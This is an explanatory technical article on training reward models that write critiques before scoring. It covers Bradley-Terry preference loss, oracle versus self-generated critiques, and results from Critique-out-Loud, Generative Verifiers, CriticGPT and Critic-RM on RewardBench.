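# Training Reward Models to Write Their Own Critiques Without Oracle Critiques

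## Reward models that write a critique before they score

A reward model scores or compares a language model's answers. Developers need one because nobody can write down a formula for most of what they want from an answer, such as helpfulness or suitable caution. Instead, they collect human judgements, fit a model to them, and use that model in place of the people. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, which returns a reward after each action. In RLHF, however, developers train the reward model on human preferences, so its mistakes become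 part of the training target.

Most reward models output only a number. A newer kind first writes a critique of what is right and wrong with the answer, then gives its judgement.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs. Each pair has two answers to the same prompt, with the better one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The labels can come from a person, a stronger language model, or an automatic check against a known result. Human labels are noisy. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the ceiling on accuracy for some widely used older preference sets at 60 to 70%, because the annotators disagreed so often.

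A statistical model of paired comparisons, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, turns such pairs into scores. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength, and that the probability of one item beating another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. If each strength is written as e^r, where r is a score that may take any value, the probability becomes

P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

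Suppose a reward model gives answer A a reward of 1.2 and answer B a reward of 0.4. Since e^1.2 is about 3.32 and e^0.4 is about 1.49, the model's probability that A is the preferred answer is 3.32 / 4.81, or about 0.69. This probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, 0.8, so rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same result. A reward from such a model therefore means little until it is compared with the reward of another answer to the same prompt.

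The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled preference. If the label favours A, the loss is −ln 0.69, about 0.37. If the label favours B, the model gave that preference a probability of only 0.31, and the loss is about 1.17. Training lowers the average loss over many pairs by raising the chosen answer's reward relative to the rejected one's, with a stronger push on pairs that the model ranks incorrectly. The loss doesn't include the reason for a preference, so it is calculated the same way whether B loses because of a false date or a rude tone.

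### One forward pass, or a written critique

A scalar reward model is a language model modified to output only a number. In the common construction that Lambert describes, a small added layer, the reward head, computes that number from the network's internal state at the last token of the answer. The model does not use the language-modelling head, the layer that would normally produce words.

The model must therefore judge the answer in one forward pass, a single run of the prompt and answer through the network's layers. If a twenty-line solution has a slip in line twelve, the network has a fixed number of layers in which to find the slip, trace its consequences and weigh it against whatever is good in the rest. It cannot write down an intermediate result to use later. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, suspected that this limit holds scalar models back,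 and had their model write a critique before scoring.

Writing a critique gives a reward model more computation before it scores. A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Each new token takes another forward pass, which can draw on all the text so far. A 200-token critique therefore gives the model about 200 more passes and a record of what it has found so far. It also gives people reasons they can read and dispute, which a reward of 0.4 does not. However, writing critiques makes scoring slower and more expensive, and the model doesn't necessarily use what it writes. It can produce a long critique and still base its score on reasons that don't appear in it.

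Reward models use the critique in one of two designs. In the first, the model keeps both its language-modelling head, which writes the critique, and its reward head, which computes a score from the prompt, answer and critique. Wu (2025) calls these models "semi-scalar" in the survey *Sailing by the Stars*. Critique-out-Loud has this form, as does Critic-RM, which uses preference labels to filter a model's own critiques. The score works just as a scalar model's does, so the Bradley-Terry loss still applies, with the critique as an added input.

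In the other design, the model writes its critique and then states its verdict in the same text, without using a reward head. Lambert reprints a typical prompt that asks a language model to compare two assistants' answers, explain itself briefly, ignore the order and length of the answers, and finish with a letter for the winner or for a tie. Other prompts ask for a score on a scale. These models are called generative reward models, though usage varies. *RightDiff* (2026) reserves the term for models that write a free-form judgement before they commit to a preference, whereas the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also includes models trained to predict a single label token, whose probability serves as the score. A model that outputs only a label writes no critique and has the same one-pass limit as a scalar model.

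Neither design specifies how the model learns to write a good critique. The Bradley-Terry loss can train a reward head to use an existing critique, but it can't directly train the model to choose better words for the critique, because the model samples those words and the gradient doesn't pass back through sampling. The same is true of a verdict written in words, so developers need another way to train the text.

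### Oracle critiques and self-generated critiques

The most direct way is supervised fine-tuning. Developers show the model an input together with a target text and adjust its parameters so that each token of the target becomes more probable, given the input and the tokens before it. For a prompt x, an answer y and a target critique with tokens c₁, c₂ and so on, the loss is

−[log p(c₁ | x, y) + log p(c₂ | x, y, c₁) + …]

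Because this is imitation, somebody has to supply the target critiques. The loss also does not depend on whether a target critique is true, so if it criticizes the answer for an error the answer does not contain, training still makes the model more likely to write that criticism.

An oracle critique is a critique written by a person or a stronger teacher model and used as a training target. Ankner and colleagues, who use this term, wrote that human critiques would be ideal, but they approximated them with critiques from a much larger language model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct.

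A critique counts as an oracle critique because of its source, and the training procedure treats it as correct even though it may be wrong. *CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of how well language models criticise, gives some idea of how often a strong teacher of that period erred. GPT-4-turbo drafted the benchmark's reference critiques, and human annotators reviewed and revised them. For mathematics and code, the model had to be given the correct answers first because it struggled to criticise such work unaided. When the same model had to choose the better of two answers, and got credit only if it chose correctly in both orders of presentation, it succeeded on 57% of the pairs, compared with about 25% for random guessing. Its written feedback did much better, averaging 7.84 on a scale that fixes the human-revised references at 8. That score is somewhat suspect, because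 GPT-4 did the grading and the references began as GPT-4-turbo drafts. Today's teachers are much stronger.

A self-generated critique is one written by the same model that is being trained to judge. The distinction matters only during training, since a trained reward model writes all its own critiques. It can also blur, because a model can first imitate oracle critiques and then train on its own, which are strongly influenced by the ones it imitated. A model that has never seen an oracle critique starts with whatever ability to criticise it picked up in earlier training, and its training needs some other way to separate good critiques from bad ones.

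Methods have moved towards that second position. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how researchers at first only prompted existing models to judge, then turned to supervised fine-tuning and to direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of a preferred text relative to a rejected one without a separate reward model. More recently, they have used reinforcement learning in which the model earns a reward when its output passes a check. For a judge, the easiest check is whether the verdict matches the preference label, and this requires no target critique.

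### Best-of-N selection and the two RewardBenches

One way to test whether critiques improve a reward model is best-of-N selection. A language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user receives the one with the highest score. No parameters change, so the test takes much less compute than a full training run, and the result depends only on how the reward model ranks answers to the same prompt. A reward model that can only compare two answers, rather than score each one, has to pick the best through a kind of tournament.

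The other measure is a benchmark of labelled answers. Lambert and colleagues built the first widely used one, RewardBench, in 2024. Each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The reward model gets the item right if it scores the chosen answer higher, so guessing would average 50%. The main set has 2,985 items in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. In many of them the rejected answer has a definite fault, such as a bug in a program.

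Most early results on critique-writing reward models are RewardBench scores, which are now dated. They can still show that one training recipe beat another within a single study, but they are of little use for judging how good a model is by present standards. The best model in the original RewardBench paper already scored 89.0. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) later reported that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF training.

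The successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), is harder. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unreleased queries from real users, in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (whether the answer stays on the question) and ties. Outside the ties domain, each prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. The ties domain has questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model must score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers must be larger than the spread among the correct ones. Leading models on the old benchmark scored at least 20 points lower on the new one. The new benchmark's labels are also open to doubt. In the factuality domain, which has a quarter of the prompts, an answer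 was labeled accurate or inaccurate when two language models gave the same verdict, and humans spot-checked the labels.

A scalar reward model can outscore larger models that write critiques on RewardBench 2. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, at 84.1, and two generative models four times its size, RM-R1 and RRM-32B, at 71.0 and 70.1. This is weak evidence against critiques because the three models also differ in base model and training data. *RRC* (2026) holds the preference data fixed and finds that generative models are clearly better than scalar ones at ranking answers. It describes its results as preliminary, but cites two earlier studies that agree. I think critiques may still help, but good preference data can outweigh their benefit.

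A reward model's benchmark score also only partly predicts how well it trains a language model. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the RewardBench 2 score and results in best-of-N selection. When they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, low scores did identify the poor ones, but models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models. Some high-scoring reward models did badly because they were built from a different base model than the language model being trained. Generative models seem to lose part of their advantage in reinforcement learning. *RRC* reports only marginal gains over scalar models when the probability of the verdict token serves as the reward. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a trained 4-billion-parameter judge that answered immediately brought the language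 model to a peak rating of 961, compared with 803 for a judge of the same size that reasoned first. Without that training, the judge that reasoned first did better. This result covers one model size in one test arena, so it may not generalise, but it is evidence against assuming that more writing always makes a reward model better for training.

Both RewardBenches check only which answer a model picks, not its critique. A model that picks the right program because it is longer, and then reports a bug that does not exist in the other, gets full marks. Training that rewards only a correct verdict also ignores the quality of the critique. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that a model trained this way can pick its winner from length or style and then produce judgements to fit. Oracle critiques were meant to prevent this by showing the model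 what a sound critique looks like, but they are expensive and can be wrong, and when there is no stronger model to act as teacher, they have to come from people. Researchers disagree about what outside signal, if any, a model needs in their place to learn that its critique is good.

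## The case for critiques written by an oracle

Researchers first trained language models to write critiques for people. A critique that pointed out a bug or a missing fact could help a human evaluator who would otherwise have overlooked it. Researchers later used critiques to produce a reward model's score. In nearly all of this early work, the critiques or the standard for judging them came from outside the model, for good reasons.

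### Critiques written and rated by people

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned language models to imitate critiques written by paid labellers. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. In each round of data collection, the team trained a model to write summaries, had labellers critique them, and then trained a new model on all the data collected so far. In one example, the model placed a story about "King Steve" in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting is a video game. Because the labellers critiqued the model's own summaries, the new model learned about mistakes that models like it make.

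Labellers who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more faults than those who worked alone. They might have accepted false criticisms, so the team also asked some labellers to write summaries with a hidden flaw. Other labellers found that flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The model's critiques were still much less helpful than the human critiques it had learned to imitate, and models seemed able to detect faults that they left out of their critiques.

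Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that critiques code, mainly on people's ratings of critiques. Contractors edited subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as though they had caught it in a code review. Each contractor then ranked four critiques of the altered program, three from models and one that was the contractor's own description of the bug. CriticGPT learned from these ratings through RLHF, with a reward model that scored critiques instead of answers.

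The bugs were inserted to make the ratings reliable. When contractors compared critiques of ordinary programs without a known bug to refer to, they often disagreed about which critique was better. Critics trained only on these comparisons did much worse in automated tests, and McAleese and colleagues suspect that the disagreement weakened the reward model. This is a strong argument for some kind of oracle, because if experienced programmers can't reliably tell a good critique from a bad one without knowing where the bug is, a model judging its own critiques will probably struggle too.

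The same study also gives a reason to doubt that people make a good oracle. Its human reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique, but CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs. On programs with naturally occurring model errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones in 63% of comparisons. The human reviewers did invent far fewer bugs and make fewer petty complaints. They came from OpenAI's ordinary pool of contractors, and better reviewers surely exist, but by 2024 human critiques were no longer an obvious gold standard for code.

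### A stronger model's critiques as an input to the score

Critiques from a large language model were the cheaper alternative, and *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues, 2024) measured how much they could help a reward model. An outside model critiqued each answer in a preference pair. The researchers attached each critique to its answer and trained a scalar reward model on the combined text, using a version of the Bradley-Terry loss. The reward model only produced scores, so the same outside model also critiqued each new answer before the reward model scored it.

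The quality of the critiques mattered a great deal. A reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model and trained on 5,000 human-labelled pairs got 55% of RewardBench's reasoning items right without critiques. Critiques from GPT-4-Turbo raised this to 75%. Critiques from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model lowered it to 43%, which is worse than guessing. A weak reward model can therefore do better with no critiques than with bad ones, which is a good reason to get critiques from the strongest source available.

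Ye and colleagues estimate that a good critique is worth about 40 ordinary preference pairs. A reward model trained on 5,000 pairs with GPT-4-Turbo critiques scored higher on RewardBench than one trained on 40 times as many pairs (200,000) without critiques. With critiques from Command R+, Cohere's 103-billion-parameter model, 5,000 pairs were equivalent to about 90,000 pairs without critiques, or 18 for each pair with critiques. Each pair had two critiques, one for each answer, so a single critique is worth half of these figures.

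A larger problem with the comparison is that GPT-4-Turbo also criticised the test answers, so the reward model had a much stronger judge's opinion as input while it was being scored. The figure of 40 therefore combines the effect of training on critiques with that of seeing them during the test. Ye and colleagues checked whether the reward model was merely repeating the outside model's judgement by asking Command R+ to rate each answer from 0 to 10. It rated the better answer higher in only 7% of the reasoning pairs, far behind the reward models that used its critiques. But guessing would get about 50%, so the low score suggests that Command R+ gave most pairs equal ratings and that ties counted as failures. This makes the check weak evidence that the reward models did more than repeat its judgement.

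The benefit also shrank when the reward model had other sources of knowledge. By 200,000 pairs, critiques from Command R+ made little difference to the overall score. Command R, a 35-billion-parameter model with a lot of prior preference training, gained little from critiques. It got 90% of the reasoning items right without them and 87% with critiques from GPT-4-Turbo.

### How Critique-out-Loud was trained

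A reward model is awkward to use if it needs a stronger model for every score. Critique-out-Loud, introduced by Ankner and colleagues in August 2024, needs an oracle only during training and writes its own critiques afterwards.

The prompts came from two public collections covering chat, instruction following and reasoning. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two answers to each prompt. The oracle, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, labelled the better answer as preferred and wrote a critique of each. For the critiques, it saw one answer at a time and was instructed to describe everything good and bad about that answer without giving a numerical score. Each training example contained a prompt x, a chosen answer y⁺, a rejected answer y⁻, and their critiques c⁺ and c⁻.

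Training then had three steps.

1. **Imitate the oracle.** The model learned to write critiques by supervised fine-tuning on the oracle's text. The loss, L_SFT, is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on a critique's tokens, added up over the critiques of both answers, so the model learns to criticise chosen and rejected answers alike.

2. **Replace the oracle's critiques.** The fine-tuned model wrote a new critique of every answer in the training set. These critiques, ĉ⁺ and ĉ⁻, took the place of the oracle's. Ankner and colleagues did not filter out the bad ones.

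3. **Train the scorer.** They added a reward head and trained it together with the rest of the network on a joint loss:

   L_RM = −log σ(r(x, y⁺, ĉ⁺) − r(x, y⁻, ĉ⁻))

   L_CLoud = L_RM + λ · L_SFT

Here r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so L_RM is the Bradley-Terry loss with a critique as an extra input. L_SFT now uses the model's own critiques as targets. The weight of that term is λ, and a search over three values gave 1.25 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.75 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

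The joint loss needs its second term, L_SFT, because the reward head and the language-modelling head share the same network. If L_RM alone trained that network, the model could lose its ability to write a usable critique. L_SFT guards against this, but it can't do much to improve the critiques. When a model imitates its own unfiltered samples, the updates roughly cancel on average, because the samples already reflect what the model was likely to write. Most of what Critique-out-Loud learned about writing critiques after pretraining must therefore have come from imitating the oracle.

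### Results, and the effect of oracle critiques on the scorer

Ankner and colleagues compared Critique-out-Loud with scalar reward models built from the same base models and trained on the same preference pairs. Critique-out-Loud's average accuracy on RewardBench was 4.65 percentage points higher at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 points higher at 70 billion. On chat and safety, the 8-billion-parameter model with critiques beat the 70-billion-parameter model without them.

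They also used each reward model for best-of-N selection on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote up to 16 answers to each prompt, the reward model picked one, and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct compared it with an answer from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. With 16 answers, critiques raised the win rate by 1.84 points for the smaller reward model and 0.89 points for the larger. The second gain is only four or five prompts out of 500, though the researchers averaged the results over four sets of sampled answers. Scoring several critiques of each answer and averaging the rewards slightly improved accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning items but did not improve results on ArenaHard.

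The most informative experiment left out the step that replaced the oracle's critiques. The reward head learned from critiques by the 405-billion-parameter model, but in the tests it had to score answers using critiques by the smaller model. RewardBench accuracy fell by 5.60 points at 8 billion parameters and 3.03 points at 70 billion. The win rates in best-of-16 selection fell by 3.31 and 1.56 points. Adding these losses to the original gains gives a rough comparison with the scalar models:

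| Test | Model size | Critique-out-Loud minus scalar model | Change when the reward head learns from oracle critiques | Resulting difference from scalar model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 8B | +4.65 | −5.60 | −0.95 |
| RewardBench | 70B | +5.84 | −3.03 | +2.81 |
| Best-of-16 | 8B | +1.84 | −3.31 | −1.47 |
| Best-of-16 | 70B | +0.89 | −1.56 | −0.67 |

In three of the four cases, a model whose reward head was trained on the oracle's critiques did worse than a model without critiques. This may seem odd, because the oracle's critiques were almost certainly better than the ones that replaced them.

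The two heads need different critiques because they learn different things. The language-modelling head has to learn to write better critiques than it already can, so it needs examples from a better critic. The reward head has to learn how much a given critique should change the score. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the oracle is right nine times out of ten when it reports a calculation error, and the smaller model only six times out of ten. A reward head trained on the oracle's critiques would learn to lower the score sharply for any reported error. Once the smaller model was writing the critiques, that head would mark down many correct answers. A head trained on the smaller model's critiques would learn to give them less weight and the answer itself more.

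This explanation fits the larger drop at 8 billion parameters, where the model's critiques presumably differ more from the oracle's. Ankner and colleagues also attribute the drop to a shift between the critiques seen in training and those seen in use, but they did not test whether the important difference was accuracy, wording or length.

In one of their published examples, the reward head ranks two answers correctly even though the critique of the wrong one is plainly unsound. The prompt asks for the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal. The right answer is −2, since twice its reciprocal is −1, and one less than that is −2. The rejected answer gives −1. The 8-billion-parameter model's critique of the rejected answer calls −1 "the only valid solution", while its critique of the right answer says the quadratic formula needs more explanation. The model still scored the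 right answer higher, at 0.0027 against −0.0149. One example can't show how often this happens, but the scores here must depend on something other than the critiques' verdicts on the mathematics.

### How far the Critique-out-Loud results support an oracle

Both reward models started as base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. A base model asked to criticise an answer may instead carry on the conversation or write another question, so the oracle's critiques had to teach it what a critique is as well as how to write a good one. An instruction-trained model can already write a passable critique when asked, so it may need much less help. Ankner and colleagues didn't try starting from such a model or training without an oracle. Their results show that the method works with an oracle, but not that the oracle is necessary.

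The results are also harder to interpret because Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct supplied both the preference labels and the critiques. For each pair, the scalar models learned only which answer Llama preferred, while Critique-out-Loud also learned from two long critiques explaining the answers' strengths and weaknesses. Some of the improvement may come from this extra information about Llama's preferences, and not from writing a critique before scoring. A useful control would be a scalar model that first learned to imitate the oracle's critiques but then scored answers without writing any.

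The best-of-16 results are the most vulnerable to this problem, because the same large model also judged which answers won. A reward model that had learned the large model's preferences would do well whether or not people shared them. RewardBench's labels come from other sources, so the gains of 4.65 and 5.84 points on it are better evidence.

### Critiques written with a correct solution in view

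In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) argued that Ankner and colleagues' method would produce poor critiques on reasoning problems because it kept every critique the oracle wrote, including the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues, whose paper came out the same month, also trained on model-written critiques, but they gave the model that wrote them some help.

A verifier is a reward model that judges whether a solution is correct. The verifier here writes a step-by-step check of the solution, called a rationale, and then answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the solution is correct. The probability of "Yes" is the score, so there is no separate reward head. Training uses ordinary next-token prediction on example rationales and their verdicts, with some correct solutions mixed in so that the model also practises solving problems.

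For grade-school mathematics, the example rationales came from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. The simplest approach would have been to ask it to check each solution and keep the rationales that reached the right verdict. Zhang and colleagues found that the rationales kept this way were often poor, because a model that guesses between "Yes" and "No" will be right half the time. Suppose Gemini properly checks 40 of 100 solutions and guesses on the other 60. About 30 guesses will be right, so the filter keeps about 70 rationales, and about 30 of them give no real reason for their verdict.

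They therefore showed Gemini a reference solution while it wrote, and applied the filter afterwards. Any model-written solution that reached the known final answer could serve as the reference. Gemini could compare it with the solution being critiqued and point to the error where they diverged. The smaller Gemma models trained on these rationales never saw the reference solutions, so they had to learn to find the same errors without them.

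In one test problem, Tim replaces a $60 cable subscription with Netflix at $10 and two other services that cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. The proposed solution treats $10 as the combined price of the two services, so it arrives at $8 after the discount instead of $16. A conventional verifier gave this solution a score of 0.999 out of 1. The rationale-writing verifier found the mistake and gave the solution 0.0015.

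Using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma verifier to choose among Gemini's solutions to the grade-school test problems raised the share solved from 73% to 93.4%. The reference solutions significantly improved the verifier. Training on several rationales for each solution also helped, perhaps because their errors partly averaged out. On two word puzzles, where a program wrote training rationales that were guaranteed to be correct, selecting answers with the verifier worked nearly as well as using the answer key.

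The verifiers also beat Gemini 1.0 Pro when it judged solutions without a reference, although Gemini was the more capable model and had written their training data. I think this is the best evidence for oracle critiques. It suggests that a teacher doesn't have to be a better judge than its student will become, as long as it has information during training that the student will lack later. Zhang and colleagues point out that they needed no model stronger than the one that wrote the solutions. But their Gemma verifiers learned from a different, more capable model, so for them the rationales were oracle critiques. The experiment doesn't show whether a model could teach itself this way.

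### What oracle critiques cost

Human critiques are expensive. The median critique in the CriticGPT study took about 50 minutes, and at that rate 10,000 would take more than 8,000 hours of skilled work. Critiques from a large language model cost much less, but these methods need many of them. Critique-out-Loud needed two for every preference pair in its training set. The method that Ye and colleagues used needs a new one for every answer the reward model scores, including those that reinforcement learning constantly produces.

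The critiques can also go out of date. A better language model makes different mistakes, and critiques of its predecessor's answers may not teach a reward model to recognise them. Saunders and colleagues dealt with this by collecting data in rounds. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to insert bugs that an existing critic would sometimes miss, and had to update that critic twice during the project to keep the bugs difficult.

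The oracle's text also differs from the student's. Critique-out-Loud corrects this mismatch for the reward head, but the language-modelling head still learns its critiques by imitation. It is trained to predict each token after a passage that the oracle wrote, but in use it has to continue from its own text. It therefore has little practice at noticing and recovering from its own errors, such as misreading a line at the start of a critique. A small model may also learn to copy the form of an expert critique more easily than the checking behind it. The critique that endorsed −1, for example, reads like a careful review and even advises verifying the solution, but it gets the arithmetic wrong.

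The hardest problem is that the most capable models may have no stronger model to learn from. People are an uncertain substitute, since paid reviewers were already finding fewer bugs than CriticGPT in 2024. McAleese and colleagues also gave contractors 20 minutes to decide which of two programs correctly solved a difficult programming-competition problem, and comments from an early critic did not significantly help them.

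Reference solutions can avoid this problem when somebody knows the right answer or a program can check it. They help much less with an essay or advice on a difficult conversation, where there may be many good answers and no answer key. For responses like these, the developer often has only a preference label.

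## The case for filtering a model's own critiques with preference labels

A preference label shows which answer people preferred but not why. A developer can still use it to test a model's critiques without reading them. If the model critiques two answers and gives the higher score to the one people rejected, at least one of the critiques is probably missing something.

This suggests an easy substitute for the oracle, which is to count a critique as good if its score agrees with the human preference. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the main case for this approach with Critic-RM, a reward model built at Meta. The model critiques both answers in every preference pair, then trains on its own critiques from the pairs where its scores match the label.

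Training any reward model already requires preference labels, so using them to filter critiques requires no extra annotation or stronger teacher. Because the model writes its own critiques, the reward head also largely avoids the mismatch that oracle critiques caused in Critique-out-Loud.

### The critique as a latent variable

A latent variable is a quantity that a statistical model includes but the data do not show. Preference data show two answers and a label, without the reasoning that connects them. Yu and colleagues treat a critique of each answer as the missing link. Let c⁺ be a critique of the chosen answer y⁺, and c⁻ a critique of the rejected answer y⁻. The probability of the label is then an average over all the critiques that an ideal critic might write:

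P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ | x) = Σ p*(c⁺ | x, y⁺) · p*(c⁻ | x, y⁻) · P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ | x, c⁺, c⁻)

The symbol ≻ means "is preferred to", and the sum runs over every possible pair of critiques. The ideal distribution p* gives the probability that a perfect critic would write each one. Nobody knows p*, and nobody can add up a term for every possible text. The model can, however, write critiques of its own. If q is the distribution of those critiques, the same probability can take the form of an average over samples from q:

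P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ | x) = E_q [ P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ | x, c⁺, c⁻) · p*(c⁺) p*(c⁻) / (q(c⁺) q(c⁻)) ]

Here p*(c⁺) is short for p*(c⁺ | x, y⁺), and likewise for the other terms. The fraction corrects for the difference between the model's critiques and those the ideal critic would write.

The training loss is minus the logarithm of this average. Minus log is a convex function, so Jensen's inequality applies, and minus the log of an average is never larger than the average of the minus logs. Suppose that two equally likely pairs of critiques lead to preference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. Their average is 0.6, and −ln 0.6 is about 0.51. The separate values, −ln 0.9 and −ln 0.3, are about 0.11 and 1.20, and they average about 0.65. Moving the logarithm inside the average therefore gives an upper bound on the loss:

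−log P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ | x) ≤ E_q[ −log P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ | x, c⁺, c⁻) ] + KL(q(c⁺) ‖ p*(c⁺)) + KL(q(c⁻) ‖ p*(c⁻))

The first term on the right is the preference loss given the critiques, the same Bradley-Terry loss that Critique-out-Loud used. The other two terms are Kullback-Leibler divergences, which measure how far one distribution is from another and equal zero only when the two are the same. Minimizing them moves the model's critiques closer to the ideal ones.

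The direction of the inequality matters because lowering an upper bound limits how high the true loss can be, while a lower bound could fall even if the true loss stayed high. Yu and colleagues printed the inequality backwards in the first version, posted in November 2024. The appendix of the published version has it right, but the main text still writes the loss as equal to the sum of the terms.

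The bound doesn't tell anyone how to train the critic, because p* is still unknown. Yu and colleagues fill this gap with a hypothesis, that good critiques agree with human preference labels. They select K of the model's own critiques of each answer and treat them as the ideal, with equal probability for each and zero for every other text. The divergences in the bound would then be infinite, since a language model always gives some probability to other texts. Yu and colleagues reverse their direction, for the related reason that the original one may leave the model with little variety in what it writes. For each answer, the reversed divergence comes to

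L_crit = −(1/K) · [log q(c₁ | x, y) + … + log q(c_K | x, y)] + constant

Apart from the constant, this is the supervised fine-tuning loss averaged over the selected critiques, with the model's own text in place of the oracle's. After the reversal, the total may no longer be an upper bound on the original loss. The derivation explains why a developer might train on a preference loss and a critique loss together. It gives no reason to think that labels pick out good critiques, so evidence for that claim has to come from the experiments.

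### How Critic-RM selects its critiques

Critic-RM starts from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model writes 10 critiques of each answer in a preference pair and ends each critique with a score from 1 to 10. It sees one answer at a time and does not see the preference label. The prompt depends on the task. For mathematics, the prompt includes instructions to solve the problem first and then compare that solution with the answer.

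Critic-RM then averages the ten scores for each answer. It keeps the pair only if the preferred answer has the higher average, so it drops ties. The scores below are invented. In the first pair, a user asks for a summary in three sentences, and the rejected answer has eight. In the second, a user asks when the Suez Canal opened. The preferred answer is just "1869", while the rejected one is a polished paragraph that gives 1896.

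| Invented pair | Scores for preferred answer | Mean | Scores for rejected answer | Mean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 8, 7, 9, 8, 6, 8, 7, 9, 8, 7 | 7.7 | 6, 7, 5, 8, 6, 4, 6, 7, 5, 6 | 6.0 | Kept |
| Suez Canal | 6, 7, 6, 5, 9, 6, 7, 6, 5, 6 | 6.3 | 8, 8, 7, 9, 8, 3, 8, 7, 9, 8 | 7.5 | Dropped |

All twenty critiques of the summaries go on to the next step, including the one that gave the eight-sentence summary an 8. In the Suez pair, nine critiques of the rejected answer didn't mention the wrong date. One critique pointed out the error and gave the answer a 3, but Critic-RM discards it with the others.

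The label therefore decides which pairs the model learns from. It doesn't decide which of the ten critiques of an answer is best. The model makes that choice itself, in one of two ways:

- In the summarising version, the model reads the ten critiques and writes a new one. The prompt tells it to cover the major strengths and weaknesses and to ignore points that are incorrect or minor. Shuffling the order of the critiques produces different summaries.
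- In the ranking version, the model gives each critique a score from 1 to 10, and Critic-RM keeps the top two. The prompt asks whether the critique identifies real strengths and weaknesses, finds the cause of a weakness, and would help someone improve the answer.

Filtering critiques with preference labels lets the model learn from its own text, unlike the unfiltered imitation in Critique-out-Loud. Suppose 40% of a model's critiques check the arithmetic, but 60% of the selected ones do. Training the model to imitate the selected critiques makes it check the arithmetic more often.

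Training takes two passes through the data and combines the two losses:

L = λ · L_crit + (1 − λ) · L_pref

The weight λ is 1 during the first pass, so the model learns only to write critiques. During the second pass it falls steadily from 1 to 0.1, which shifts training toward the reward. Yu and colleagues chose this order because critique writing benefits from training on varied examples, whereas reward models tend to overfit when trained on the same pairs more than once. The scores from 1 to 10 were only for filtering, so the finished model doesn't need them.

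### The gain over a scalar model

Yu and colleagues compared Critic-RM with a scalar reward model trained from the same base model on the same preference pairs. The table gives their accuracy on RewardBench, along with the published result for the base model used directly as a judge.

| Model | Chat | Hard chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as judge | 97.2 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 | 84.0 |
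| Scalar reward model | 98.3 | 74.5 | 88.0 | 83.8 | 86.4 |
| Critic-RM, summarising | 98.0 | 77.0 | 88.9 | 94.5 | 89.6 |
| Critic-RM, ranking | 97.5 | 79.6 | 90.6 | 94.1 | 90.5 |

Critic-RM improved on the scalar model's score of 86.4 by 3.2 percentage points with summaries and 4.1 with ranking. Yu and colleagues report these as relative gains of 3.7% and 4.7%. Critic-RM made about 24% fewer mistakes than the scalar model with summaries and 30% fewer with ranking. Averaging the reward over 32 critiques of each answer raised the two scores slightly further, to 90.5 and 91.0.

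Most of the improvement comes from safety. The overall score is an average of four categories, and the safety gains alone add about 2.7 points to it for the summarising version and 2.6 for the ranking version. The prompts may explain part of this. For safety items, Critic-RM's prompt includes instructions to look for dangerous content in the user's request, and states that the better answer should decline dangerous requests and not refuse harmless ones. RewardBench's safety items test nearly the same thing. A scalar model has no critique prompt, so it wouldn't normally receive these instructions. Some of the gain may therefore come from criteria the developers wrote rather than from the critiques the model learned to write. Giving the untrained judge the same prompt would help separate the two.

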